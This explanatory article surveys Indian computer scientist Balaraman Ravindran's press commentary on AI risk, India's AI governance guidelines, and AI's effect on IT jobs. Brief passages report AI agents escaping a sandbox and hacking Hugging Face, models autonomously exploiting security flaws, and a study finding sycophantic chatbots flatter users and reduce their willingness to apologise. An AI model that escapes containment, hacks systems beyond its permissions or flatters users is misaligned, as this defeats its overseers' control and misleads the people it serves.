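# Balaraman Ravindran's interviews and media commentary on AI, jobs and regulation in India

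## Who is Balaraman Ravindran, and where has he spoken about AI?

Balaraman Ravindran is an Indian computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public engineering university in Chennai. He works mainly on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. He also regularly answers questions in the Indian press about how dangerous AI is, what it will do to jobs and education, and how India should regulate it. His answers carry unusual weight because he chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, which India's IT ministry published in November 2025.

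According to his IIT Madras staff page, *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*, Ravindran earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 2004, with a thesis on abstraction in reinforcement learning, and has taught at IIT Madras since February of that year. He now heads the institute's Department of Data Science and AI, the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI (since January 2024), the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI (since August 2017) and the Centre for Responsible AI, or CeRAI (since April 2023). His standing among researchers comes from his technical work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected him a fellow in 2025, citing his contributions to reinforcement learning.

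Ravindran has held two titles named after IT services companies, which is relevant to his comments on employment because interviewers most often ask him about hiring in that industry. He was Mindtree Faculty Fellow from August 2019 to September 2024 and TCS (Tata Consultancy Services) Affiliate Professor from August 2021 to March 2024. According to IIT Madras's dates, both titles ended before his 2025 and 2026 interviews.

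### Government and international offices

In 2019 and 2020, Ravindran chaired a task force on cybersecurity for AI, which reported to the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. The work that produced the national guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group on AI under the same official. Ravindran joined the group and chaired its subcommittee on AI governance. Sources disagree on whether the advisory group or the subcommittee dates from 9 November 2023. The US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business lobby, gives that date for the advisory group in USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), while the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation, gives it for the subcommittee.

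The subcommittee finished its report in January 2025. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released it for public comment on 7 January and, according to IndiaAI, closed the consultation on 27 February. Companies, universities, think tanks, government bodies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 the ministry formed a second committee, also chaired by Ravindran, to review them and write the final text.

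*MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists the eleven members of this drafting committee. Five were serving officials, four from the ministry and its AI programme and one from the telecommunications department. The others included Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Amlan Mohanty, a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog. CeRAI credits the finished document to Ravindran and Mohanty, but a committee that included ministry staff wrote it for the ministry, so not every line is necessarily Ravindran's own opinion. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, launched the guidelines on 5 November 2025 with Ravindran present.

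In MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the committee adopts seven principles: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, systems that users and regulators can understand, and safety, resilience and sustainability. It proposes an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise that group, and proper resources for the government's existing AI Safety Institute. It recommends against a separate AI law for now, arguing that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection, information technology and crime already cover many of the risks, but it leaves room for amendments and new laws later. In the meantime, it relies on voluntary commitments by industry and on what it calls techno-legal measures, which build compliance into the technology itself. A news report on the launch,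 reposted by LexisNexis as *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), described the text as significantly changed from the January draft.

The guidelines came out under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to fund computing power, datasets, home-grown models, start-ups, skills and safety work. The Cabinet gave the mission Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees), according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The Press Information Bureau says the money covers five years from the approval in March 2024.

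Between January and July 2025, largely before the drafting committee met, Ravindran also served as a member, not chairman, of a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The national guidelines adapt their seven principles from the seven that the Reserve Bank's committee published in August 2025. An older biography, SeedToScale's *Balaraman Ravindran*, credits him with co-chairing a committee on regulating AI in financial markets, but IIT Madras lists no such chairmanship. It lists him as a member of the Reserve Bank's committee, of a financial technology committee at the securities regulator from 2017 to 2023, and of a European institute's expert committee on AI in finance and banking in 2020.

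In April 2026 the government created the coordinating body proposed in the guidelines, under the slightly longer name of AI Governance and Economic Group, as Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* records. In an order of 13 April, MeitY (2026) then appointed Ravindran to the expert committee that supports the group. He is again a member, the ministry's secretary, its top civil servant, is the chair, and three trade associations have seats. The committee briefs the group on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and India's position in international talks. Ravindran therefore helps to advise the body that his own committee proposed, and he discusses Indian policy in 2026 as an insider.

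Since 2024, Ravindran has represented India on the expert panel advising a British-sponsored scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. He also chaired the working group on Safe and Trusted AI for the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. The page for the Carnegie India podcast episode *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) lists him as "Co-Chair", but the host introduces him as the person who chaired the group, and IIT Madras gives his title as Chair. He told Nidhi Singh in the episode that the group consisted of countries and international organisations, with no companies. It produced a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed, and a plan for a shared repository of safety tests and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons.

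His most recent international appointment is to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where he is one of forty members. The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that its task is to synthesise existing research into annual reports on AI's effects, risks and opportunities, free of undue influence from governments, companies and the UN itself. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, and richer ones opposed it. Ravindran holds his seat alongside his advisory post in Delhi, so he may be speaking in either role when he comments on AI after March 2026. In the Carnegie conversation, though, he speaks mostly as the former chair of the summit working group.

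### The interviews and articles

IIT Madras lists his older appearances in its *Digital Footprint*, which goes back to an August 2017 podcast on reinforcement learning. Many of the later entries also explain the technique or discuss careers and research in the field, and they include a January 2022 session for school pupils and others. Some address general questions about AI and society, such as a May 2020 talk on whether machines would take over. These broader questions became the main subject after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

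The first substantial item of this later period was an interview by Smitha Nair, published by the news site Scroll on 10 March 2023. In *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?*, Nair (2023) asked him to explain AI, its ethical use and the case for regulation. He was then known mainly as head of the Robert Bosch Centre; CeRAI opened the following month, and the government's subcommittee came about eight months later. A webinar on guardrails for AI, part of the Times of India group's technology series, followed on 26 April. BioSpectrum, a magazine for the life sciences industry, interviewed him in October. He already had a government role when The Hindu BusinessLine published an article under his name alone on 1 December 2023. *The next (r)evolution. Managing human-allied Artificial Intelligence* (Ravindran, 2023) is about systems in which people and AI work together.

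His main piece of 2024 is *AI is going to make our jobs easy*, an essay published in the news magazine The Week on 10 August. It opens with an imagined day in an Indian village in 2047, the centenary of independence. He also began publishing newspaper columns in 2024 with Krishnan Narayanan, president of the research firm itihaasa. CeRAI's list of his publications, *Balaraman Ravindran*, includes two from that year, one in The Times of India on AI safety and one in The Indian Express on careers in data science.

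Ravindran and Narayanan wrote more in 2025, prompted by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had startled the industry that January. Their Indian Express article on how India should respond appeared at the end of the month, and Vision IAS, a civil-service coaching firm, published a digest of it, *After DeepSeek* (2025), on 31 January. Two Times of India columns that year covered AI education and whether India should build its own foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). The two men's *AI models for India*, in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, gives the fullest version of the argument about models, discussing datasets, Indian languages, computing infrastructure and research funding.

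Ravindran gave two longer press interviews later in the year. On 1 September, Business Standard published *India Needs to Think About Its LeapFrog Moment in AI Research* (Jacob, 2025), an interview conducted in Chennai about India's progress in AI. Shine Jacob began by asking when the country would have a model to compare with DeepSeek's or OpenAI's. On 17 December, six weeks after the guidelines came out, the news site Rediff published Shobha Warrier's interview, *TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen* (Warrier, 2025), which covered hiring and the hype around the most advanced models.

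For 2026, CeRAI lists a Hindustan Times column by Ravindran alone on the difference between safe and trustworthy AI, and an interview in the Hindi newspaper Jagran. On the Carnegie India podcast of 19 June, he gave his most detailed account so far of the summit and of the risks from frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose systems. Rediff interviewed him again in September 2026 and ran the interview in two parts.

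A few items have no clear date. They include The Hindu's report of a speech he gave at his old engineering college in Madurai (*Artificial Intelligence has its limits; people have unrealistic expectations of it*), Outlook Business' video conversation on the history of AI between him and a colleague, Mahesh Panchagnula (*Prof. Balaraman Ravindran Unpacks the AI Revolution*), and a television appearance mentioned by CeRAI (*Professor Ravindran on ETV regarding responsible use of AI and regulations*). CeRAI's own list omits The Week, Rediff and Carnegie, and it has no article in Mint. Matthan, Ravindran's colleague on the drafting committee, wrote the column defending the guidelines that appeared in Mint in November 2025.

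### How far the record can be trusted

The signed articles are the safest guide to what Ravindran thinks, though most have two authors and there is no way to tell which sentences are his. Interviews need more care. Business Standard, for example, labels its text "Edited excerpts", so Jacob or an editor chose which answers to print and perhaps shortened them. Newspapers usually write their own headlines. The Madurai speech is available only as a reporter's paraphrase, and the Vision IAS digest is a coaching firm's summary for exam candidates, useful mainly for dates.

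Comparing his answers across years is even harder because the questions also changed. In 2023, Scroll asked him to explain AI to newcomers. In 2025, interviewers asked about Indian models and hiring, and in June 2026 Singh asked about software that finds and exploits security flaws on its own. If he says more about one of these subjects in 2026 than he did in 2023, that may be partly because interviewers asked him about it.

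The Carnegie podcast is the richest single source because it is long and mostly unscripted, but software produced the transcript, and Carnegie warns that it may contain errors. When Ravindran names the AI system whose hacking abilities had surprised people, the transcript marks the name as unclear, and it does the same for the version number of a rival model. His answer to whether he expects a binding international treaty on AI safety in his lifetime is missing.

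## How capable and how dangerous does he think AI is?

Ravindran thinks AI is very useful but oversold, and much better at some things than others. He worries more about people trusting AI too early than about AI escaping human control.

In a December 2023 BusinessLine article, Ravindran disagreed with people who took recent advances as a sign that the "singularity", the point at which AI becomes smarter than humans, was imminent. He wrote that the AI systems of the day "still blindly follow patterns in the data" and do not truly understand the world. He wanted "human-allied" AI, in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses.

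He gave the example of a system for reading medical scans whose designer promises that it will be right 93 times out of 100. Patients cannot tell from this figure whether the system will miss seven illnesses or sometimes report a disease because the X-ray was damaged. He therefore wanted regulators to require performance guarantees for each field of use, with insurance for failures that researchers cannot foresee. He also wanted AI researchers and social scientists to look for prejudices about caste and region in Indian data, since Western work on bias would not cover them.

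Ravindran put explanation first among his principles. Many successful AI applications use "black box" models, where engineers know what the computation does but not why it produced a particular result. Even simpler models give only statistical explanations. He asked for explanations that anyone could understand, in whatever form each field already accepts.

That is a demanding standard, and by June 2026 he sounded less attached to it. When Nidhi Singh asked him on the Carnegie India podcast for the most overused term in AI safety, he said "existential risk" and "explainability" were tied. The rules of that round didn't allow him to give reasons, and he may still value explainability even if he thinks the word is overused. He also told Singh that the next dollar should go to governance, ahead of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (working out what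 happens inside a model). Explanations of today's models would depend heavily on interpretability research. The two statements don't contradict each other, but explanation does seem to have become a lower priority for him.

He has been more consistent in complaining about inflated expectations. In the speech at his old college in Madurai, apparently in July 2024, he granted that AI had immense potential but warned against relying on it too much. According to The Hindu, he added that tools like ChatGPT can produce text that conflicts with cultural values. He returned to the limits of generative AI in an October 2025 lecture, which the Bangalore International Centre (2025) advertised as a talk on using such tools "while preserving human judgment and accountability".

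He made his most specific forecasts to Rediff in December 2025. He told Warrier that the makers of frontier models would not live up to the hype about superintelligence. He doubted that present methods were the best way to reach superintelligence, or that a single superintelligent model would create much value. He thought 95% of the capability needed for an AI that could help every student in India already existed, and the rest was engineering and delivery.

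He accepted that machines outdo people, saying that no human can beat the best chess program or absorb as much knowledge as AI can. "AI is better than humans, but the improvement is very uneven," he said. He wanted a variety of models that, like people, are good at different things. One might be strong in mathematics and weak in politics. When Warrier pressed him on the next five or ten years, he spoke instead about "decades from now", and was not convinced that AI would match human intelligence uniformly even then.

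Discussing the investment boom, Ravindran recalled the "AI winters", when funding dried up after high hopes had failed. He said he "wouldn't mind an AI autumn" but did not expect another winter, because AI-assisted search and coding were already delivering useful products while the excitement about frontier models cooled.

### How the forecasts have fared

A year later, the forecast about frontier models looks poor, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Models have also improved quickly on reasoning tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models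 scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The 2023 article described the systems of 2023, so later results don't show that it described them wrongly. Whether Claude "truly understands" prime numbers also depends on what "understanding" means. But the phrase "blindly following patterns" no longer helps much in predicting what AI will fail at. The picture of AI as a set of separate specialists is also out of date, since the same general-purpose models now write software and work on research mathematics.

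His remark about unevenness has held up better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing between two safety research proposals at a time. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

The autumn has reached the stock market, though not quite for the reasons Ravindran gave. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Ravindran had expected frontier models to disappoint, but they kept improving while investors grew doubtful about financing and returns. This fits his other point, that a more powerful model need not be a more valuable product. One fall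 in share prices is not enough to settle that point, and it is too early to rule out a winter.

### Why he does not expect extinction

In September 2026 the argument over AI and human extinction reached the general press. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, as Samrat X and Sharma (2026) recount in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, an analysis for the Indian news site Newslaundry.

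Rediff published the first part of its new interview with Ravindran on 24 September, under the title *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026). He said that "a long set of decisions" comes between what an AI system produces and what happens in the world, so he saw no "clean path from AI development to human extermination".

In December 2025, Warrier asked Ravindran about losing control of AI. He responded by asking whether anyone would let automated software decide whether to press the nuclear button. He said that giving any automated system full power risks a catastrophe, and he thought the risk was higher with AI. But he said people still had control and could decide whether to give it away, which they should never do where the risk was high.

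In the second part of the 2026 interview, *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026), he said his biggest fear was that people would "rush to deploy it before AI is ready". He had told Singh in June that AI was not ready to act independently and might not be in his lifetime. For that reason, he also treats the replacement of workers as a safety matter.

An essay in the magazine Noema makes a similar argument. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will arrive, then points to several checkpoints on any path from there to extinction. But those checkpoints are warning signs that somebody has to notice and act on. Ravindran's argument has a similar weakness, because it makes extinction unlikely only if people decide to show restraint. He is right that people should keep hold of the nuclear button, but they may not, and his own greatest fear is that they will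 hand things over too soon.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, is sceptical about making rogue AI a global priority. It argues that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same damage much sooner. This supports Ravindran's doubts about runaway machines, but it also means that some of the people in his chain of decisions may want the harm, in which case their involvement doesn't help prevent it.

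AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the argument harder to defend because once a person starts an agent, it takes many steps that people used to take one at a time. In June, Singh asked about models that find security flaws on their own and exploit them in several stages. Ravindran compared this to a "black swan", an event that nobody had planned for, and was even more worried that open-weight models seemed to have significant abilities of the same kind. But he thought defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, even if India had to rely on foreign models to do it. He expected that every piece of code would eventually go through such a check, but that there would be disruption before this "new equilibrium".

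In a later incident, a group of AI agents broke out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, cited the case in a Guardian interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) summarised in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). The episode supports Ravindran's view that AI is not ready to act alone. But it also challenges his position, because the agents got past a deliberate barrier and slower deployment would not prevent an escape from a test environment.

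Still, breaking into a website is very far from killing everyone, and Ravindran's opponents have been vaguer about how AI would do that than about why. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks an AI cares mainly about reaching whatever goal people give it, and may derive subgoals that make it want to be rid of them. This explains why a machine might turn on people, but Ravindran's objection is about how it would succeed. Hinton has mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses designed by AI. Neither is fanciful, but naming them does not show that every safeguard would fail. What the agents did gives reason to think that Ravindran's chain of safeguards is shorter and weaker than he suggests, but not that it is missing.

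Ravindran came closest to answering Amodei's proposal to slow down when he asked Warrier what the economic value of building artificial superintelligence is. He said that pushing for it without knowing this would "give rise to all kinds of challenges". He had already called the big companies' race a "mad rush" in December 2025. So he shares some of Amodei's unease about the race, but because it may be a poor use of effort.

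### Does the West spread fear to protect its lead?

Ravindran told Warrier that the talk of extinction was "a narrative set by the West because they want to control a moat". In business, a moat is an advantage that rivals cannot easily overcome. On this account, Western developers frighten others away from using AI to stay ahead of them.

The suspicion has some basis, since today's leaders would presumably remain the leaders if every company slowed down together. But only three months earlier, Ravindran had told Singh that AI companies were "not the big bad wolf in the picture" and praised their support for his working group's repository of safety tests.

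The charge also doesn't fit some of the best-known alarmists well. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. He puts the chance of extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20%, but 凤凰网 reports that he uses the number to convey seriousness rather than to make a prediction, explaining that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. He told the BBC in September that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. He did think the danger had come closer, and according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he once expected it in 30 to 50 years and now says ten or fewer.

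Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further and wants governments to restrain the companies. In an interview at the Delhi summit, he accused governments of letting private firms play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Forster, 2026, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Strict rules might still favour large firms that can afford to comply, but Russell seems unlikely to be working for their advantage.

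There is also no single Western narrative. Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed Hinton's figure as resting on neither science nor research, and Nvidia profits when more people use AI. Some of the alarm also comes from India. The Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), whose title refers to the Indian principle of non-violence, argues that the country cannot be a bystander to superintelligence. Aravind (2026) interviewed Prathosh AP of the Indian Institute of Science in *‘A civilisational crisis’*, after his classroom talk about what remains for humans when AI can do the work had gone viral. He spoke about human purpose rather than extinction, but he was not repeating the marketing of Californian companies.

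Three days before Ravindran's interview appeared, Samrat X and Sharma had answered the general charge that warnings from AI bosses are self-interested. They wrote that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone, since "The two are not mutually exclusive." They overstate expert agreement when they describe a broad consensus at the cutting edge that AI may escape control, because many experts dissent. But they are right that a self-interested warning can still be true, though it deserves more checking. Ravindran's case against extinction therefore has to rest on the chain of decisions, and the talk of moats adds little to it.

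Samrat X and Sharma attribute the estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade to Coxon, who had left Anthropic. The BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) attributes it to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company. The attribution needs checking because whether the person who made the estimate still worked at Anthropic matters when judging their motives.

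### The dispute over safety at the Delhi summit

The same disagreement appears in the arguments about the India AI Impact Summit. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, dealt with existential risk from frontier models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the focus had shifted to AI's real-world impact by the Delhi summit. Some Western coverage presented this as India dropping safety.

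Ravindran rejects that. He told Singh that "more than 60 percent" of the events and discussions had focused on "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". This was a spoken estimate ("I would say"), and its categories are so broad that an event about cheaper computing power for African universities could count. The written summary of the episode leaves out "access", which makes the figure sound more like a measure of safety work than it was. Ravindran counts broadly because he thinks all these subjects help to build trust in AI, and he sees trust as wider than safety. His critics were asking about something narrower, and the 60% figure doesn't show how much of it there was.

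Aguirre and Tegmark (2026), who lead the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had asked the organisers for something narrower. They wanted joint mechanisms for evaluating extreme-risk capabilities, and a larger role for the Global South in work on biosecurity and loss of control. Ravindran defends the summit by citing company commitments on other matters. Frontier developers promised to consider the Global South and to publish figures on how people use their models. He admits that the commitments were lightweight and that two companies refused to sign. Usage figures would help a government plan for changes in employment, but they would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

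His better defence is about priorities. He said that in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling, one should not open the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". Taken literally, that is one in a million, a hundred thousand times smaller than Hinton's 10%. But he gave no period or method and was mocking a way of starting a meeting, so it would be a mistake to record the figure as his estimate, although people do not usually joke like this about a risk they consider large.

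Poor countries have more to gain from better clinics and schools, and a summit has limited time. But they would be just as exposed to a catastrophe, and would have less say in preventing it if they were left out of the discussion. The Delhi summit could have emphasized this more, since it would have given the Global South its own reason to care about frontier risk.

Ravindran also has doubts about the scientific report on AI safety that he helps to advise. He recommended it to Singh's listeners, but "particularly the previous version", because he disagreed with many things in the current one, though he did not say which.

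### The risk he thinks people neglect

Singh also asked him which safety risk gets too little attention, and he chose people's emotional dependence on AI. He had already told Warrier in December 2025 that people confide in chatbots and read empathy into the words an algorithm produces, a connection he called "very scary". In June he added AI-related psychosis and the effect on children. He compared the situation to the early days of social media, when nobody thought about what it would do to society. He said researchers should not wait until they have dealt with existential risk to study these problems.

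As evidence he described a recent study finding that people who are rude to someone on social media and then discuss it with an AI model are less likely to apologise, because the model agrees with them. He did not name the study, but it is almost certainly *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), published in Science in March 2026. "Sycophantic" here means excessively agreeable or flattering.

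Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse a user's actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

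They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of these, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the Reddit posts and read either a flattering reply or one that told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat with a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got flattery were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the imagined disputes, and 10% less willing in the real ones. They also felt more in the right.

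Ravindran's summary is close, but the conflicts were everyday disputes between people, and Reddit was only the source of some of the scenarios. More importantly, the experiments compared one kind of AI with another, so they do not show that talking to an AI makes people less likely to apologise than talking to a friend or to nobody. The harm comes from flattery, which developers can reduce. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

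The participants also reported what they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The smallest effect came from the most realistic experiment. People trusted the flattering models more and were readier to use them again, which gives companies a reason to leave the flattery in. This partly supports Ravindran's worry about dependence, but the evidence comes from single sessions with adults, not months of use by children, the group he asked about.

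## What does he expect AI to do to Indian jobs and education?

Ravindran expects AI to end Indian software companies' mass hiring of computer science graduates, but also to create new kinds of work, some of it in small firms. He worries about workers in their forties but not about young people.

India is exposed because its IT and outsourcing companies recruit graduates in bulk for routine work, much of which generative AI can now do. Software services exports alone are worth 5.2% of India's GDP, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026).

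His August 2024 essay in The Week, titled *Augmented living* in print (Ravindran, 2024), was cheerful about AI's effect on jobs. The line under the title said that AI would make jobs easier and raise productivity but was "far from replacing humans entirely". In a scene set in 2047, a village farmer wakes to the sound of a tractor that sows and harvests as needed. A smart device checks his crops, orders fertiliser and recommends where to ship the harvest, and he discusses the advice with it before deciding. The farmer's job has become easier, but the scene leaves out anyone he might once have paid to sow and harvest, whose jobs may have disappeared.

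### The end of mass campus hiring

By December 2025 he was talking more about losses. Warrier asked him about reports that AI would wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He answered that people were "only talking about one side of the issue", because new jobs were appearing too. Programming jobs would remain, he said, but TCS would no longer hire "two bus loads of kids every year". He expected colleges to teach more about structuring programs and leading projects, but said this work would employ a small number of people, "maybe a few lakhs" (a lakh is 100,000). Not all of the 4 to 5 lakh computer science graduates would get jobs in software companies.

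"A few lakhs" could mean two different things. If he meant the number hired each year, and "a few" is two or three, then 1 to 3 lakh (100,000 to 300,000) graduates a year would not be hired, or between a quarter and 60% of each class. Over five years, that makes 500,000 to 1.5 million people.

If he meant everyone employed in such work, the forecast is far harsher. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) puts the tech services workforce at 7.5 to 8 million in 2023, so two or three lakh would be at most 4% of it. With thirty-year careers, a workforce of three lakh would need about 10,000 recruits a year. The first reading seems much more likely, since he was comparing the number with a graduating class and had just said that programming was not going away. Some computer science graduates presumably never went into software, so AI would not be the cause of the whole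 shortfall.

NITI Aayog forecasts that if India carries on as it is, tech services could shrink to 6 million jobs by 2031, and customer service could fall from 2–2.5 million jobs to 1.8 million. If the country "acts strategically", the two sectors could grow to 10 million and 3.1 million. The bad scenario for tech services is a net loss of roughly 190,000 to 250,000 jobs a year, close to the shortfall in Ravindran's remark, although his figure refers to graduates rather than jobs. The two scenarios differ by more than 5 million jobs. NITI Aayog had some reason to sharpen the contrast because it was arguing for an action plan, but the wide range also suggests that no single number, including Ravindran's, deserves much weight.

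### Small firms and the TikTok comparison

Ravindran expects small companies to make up for some of the lost hiring. He told Warrier that with AI, a firm will not need to be as big as TCS or Cognizant to provide coding services, so more small companies will offer niche services and build products with less investment. He is probably right that starting a software company will get easier, but if AI lets five people do the work of fifty, a new firm will hire only five. Replacing the campus intake would require many more firms, and customers for much more software. Cheaper software may well bring in those customers, but Ravindran gave no estimate of how many.

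He argued instead from a comparison with TikTok. He said the app had created a new category of celebrity even in rural India, and that "perhaps a couple of million people" had made a living from it. AI, he said, would likewise create opportunities that nobody can imagine now. He gave no source for the TikTok figure, and it sounds like a guess. Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), which translates a Financial Times report and an Indian article on jobs into Chinese, reports that 8 to 10 million people enter the Indian labour market each year, so even about two million TikTok livelihoods would have absorbed at most a quarter of one year's entrants.

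He also didn't mention that India banned TikTok in June 2020, which forced its creators to move to other platforms or find other work. The example supports his claim that new technology creates occupations nobody planned, but it also shows how quickly those livelihoods can disappear when they depend on one foreign product. A small coding firm that relies on an American or Chinese model runs a similar risk.

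### Workers in their forties and the young

He worries most about people in their forties because they "really have to re-train themselves". He said that most of them lack the expertise to call themselves indispensable, but that those at the very top will stay.

The Financial Times report on Huxiu opens with a man who fits this description. Rakesh, a 45-year-old Oracle employee in Bengaluru with two children, finished work at about 1.30 one morning in March 2026 and learned a few hours later that he had lost his job. A union said that Oracle had laid off about 10,000 others in India. His case alone can't show that his age group suffers more than others. But Huxiu's summary mentions laid-off workers, including Oracle employees, whose new jobs pay only a quarter of their old salaries, a loss that retraining would have to make up for.

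Ravindran did not tell Warrier who should pay for the retraining. Two of his associates, Kumar and Narayanan, had already taken up that question in *AI and the Future of Work in India*, a CeRAI essay that Ravindran did not sign. They draw on the government's 2024–25 Economic Survey, which called for institutions to teach skills and "insuring institutions" to support displaced workers. They also doubt that companies will choose by themselves to build AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, and suggest subsidies and tax exemptions to encourage this. Ravindran's own optimism in December relied more on individuals. He expected AI to "put power in the hands of people", who would create the jobs.

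Ravindran was not worried for "those who are growing up in this age", because he thought they would lead the new economy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview, since the people who used to fill TCS's buses are young. He may have been thinking of children, who have time to adapt. His reassurance applies less well to someone who graduated in 2026 after a four-year degree, because they chose the course in 2022, when the buses were still coming.

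The hiring figures for 2026 are weak. According to Huxiu's summary, the top IT companies employ 5 to 6% fewer people than in 2023, and open technology jobs in June were at a 28-month low, 17% below the year before. It is less clear how much of this AI caused. *From IT to construction* (The Week, 2026) attributes the cuts in entry-level IT jobs to both automation and overhiring after the pandemic. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* offers a better clue to AI's role. It found that multinationals and firms tied into global supply chains in South Asia have cut recruitment more sharply than domestic firms (Mukherjee, 2026, *AI could erode India's outsourcing advantage, warns WB report*). The World Bank reads this as an early effect of generative AI on export services. Weak foreign demand could produce a similar pattern, though, so the evidence so far supports Ravindran's forecast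 but doesn't prove it.

### Can the industry grow while it hires fewer people?

Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, thinks the worry is "hogwash". Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026) reports his argument that companies will need IT firms more, because they must transform their businesses in complicated ways before they can use AI. He too expects new kinds of jobs, particularly in small businesses. As a founder of Infosys he isn't neutral, but the export figures support his view. Software services exports have risen from 3.3% of GDP before the pandemic to 5.2% now, and business services have more than doubled their share, to 3.3%.

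Nilekani and Ravindran could both be right. Ravindran's forecast in December was about how many graduates the big companies would hire, and a company can sell more while hiring fewer people, as one would expect if AI makes each employee more productive. Rising exports would refute his forecast only if campus recruitment rose too. The comparison with the years before the pandemic also covers a long period when generative AI hardly mattered, so it is weak evidence of what has happened since 2023.

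Outsourcing had become more prominent in the discussion by September 2026. Rediff illustrated the second part of Warrier's new interview with a picture whose caption warned of significant disruption in business process outsourcing (BPO), the industry that runs call centres and back offices for other companies. An editor probably wrote the caption, so it can't safely be treated as Ravindran's forecast. Nasscom, the industry's association, has since become gloomier too. In November, it said that AI could shrink the traditional markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

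### Where will the experienced workers come from?

In October 2026 his own centre, CeRAI, published *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a white paper that poses a more serious challenge to his optimism about the young. The news agency reports on it name no authors and do not quote Ravindran, so it would be wrong to treat its conclusions as his.

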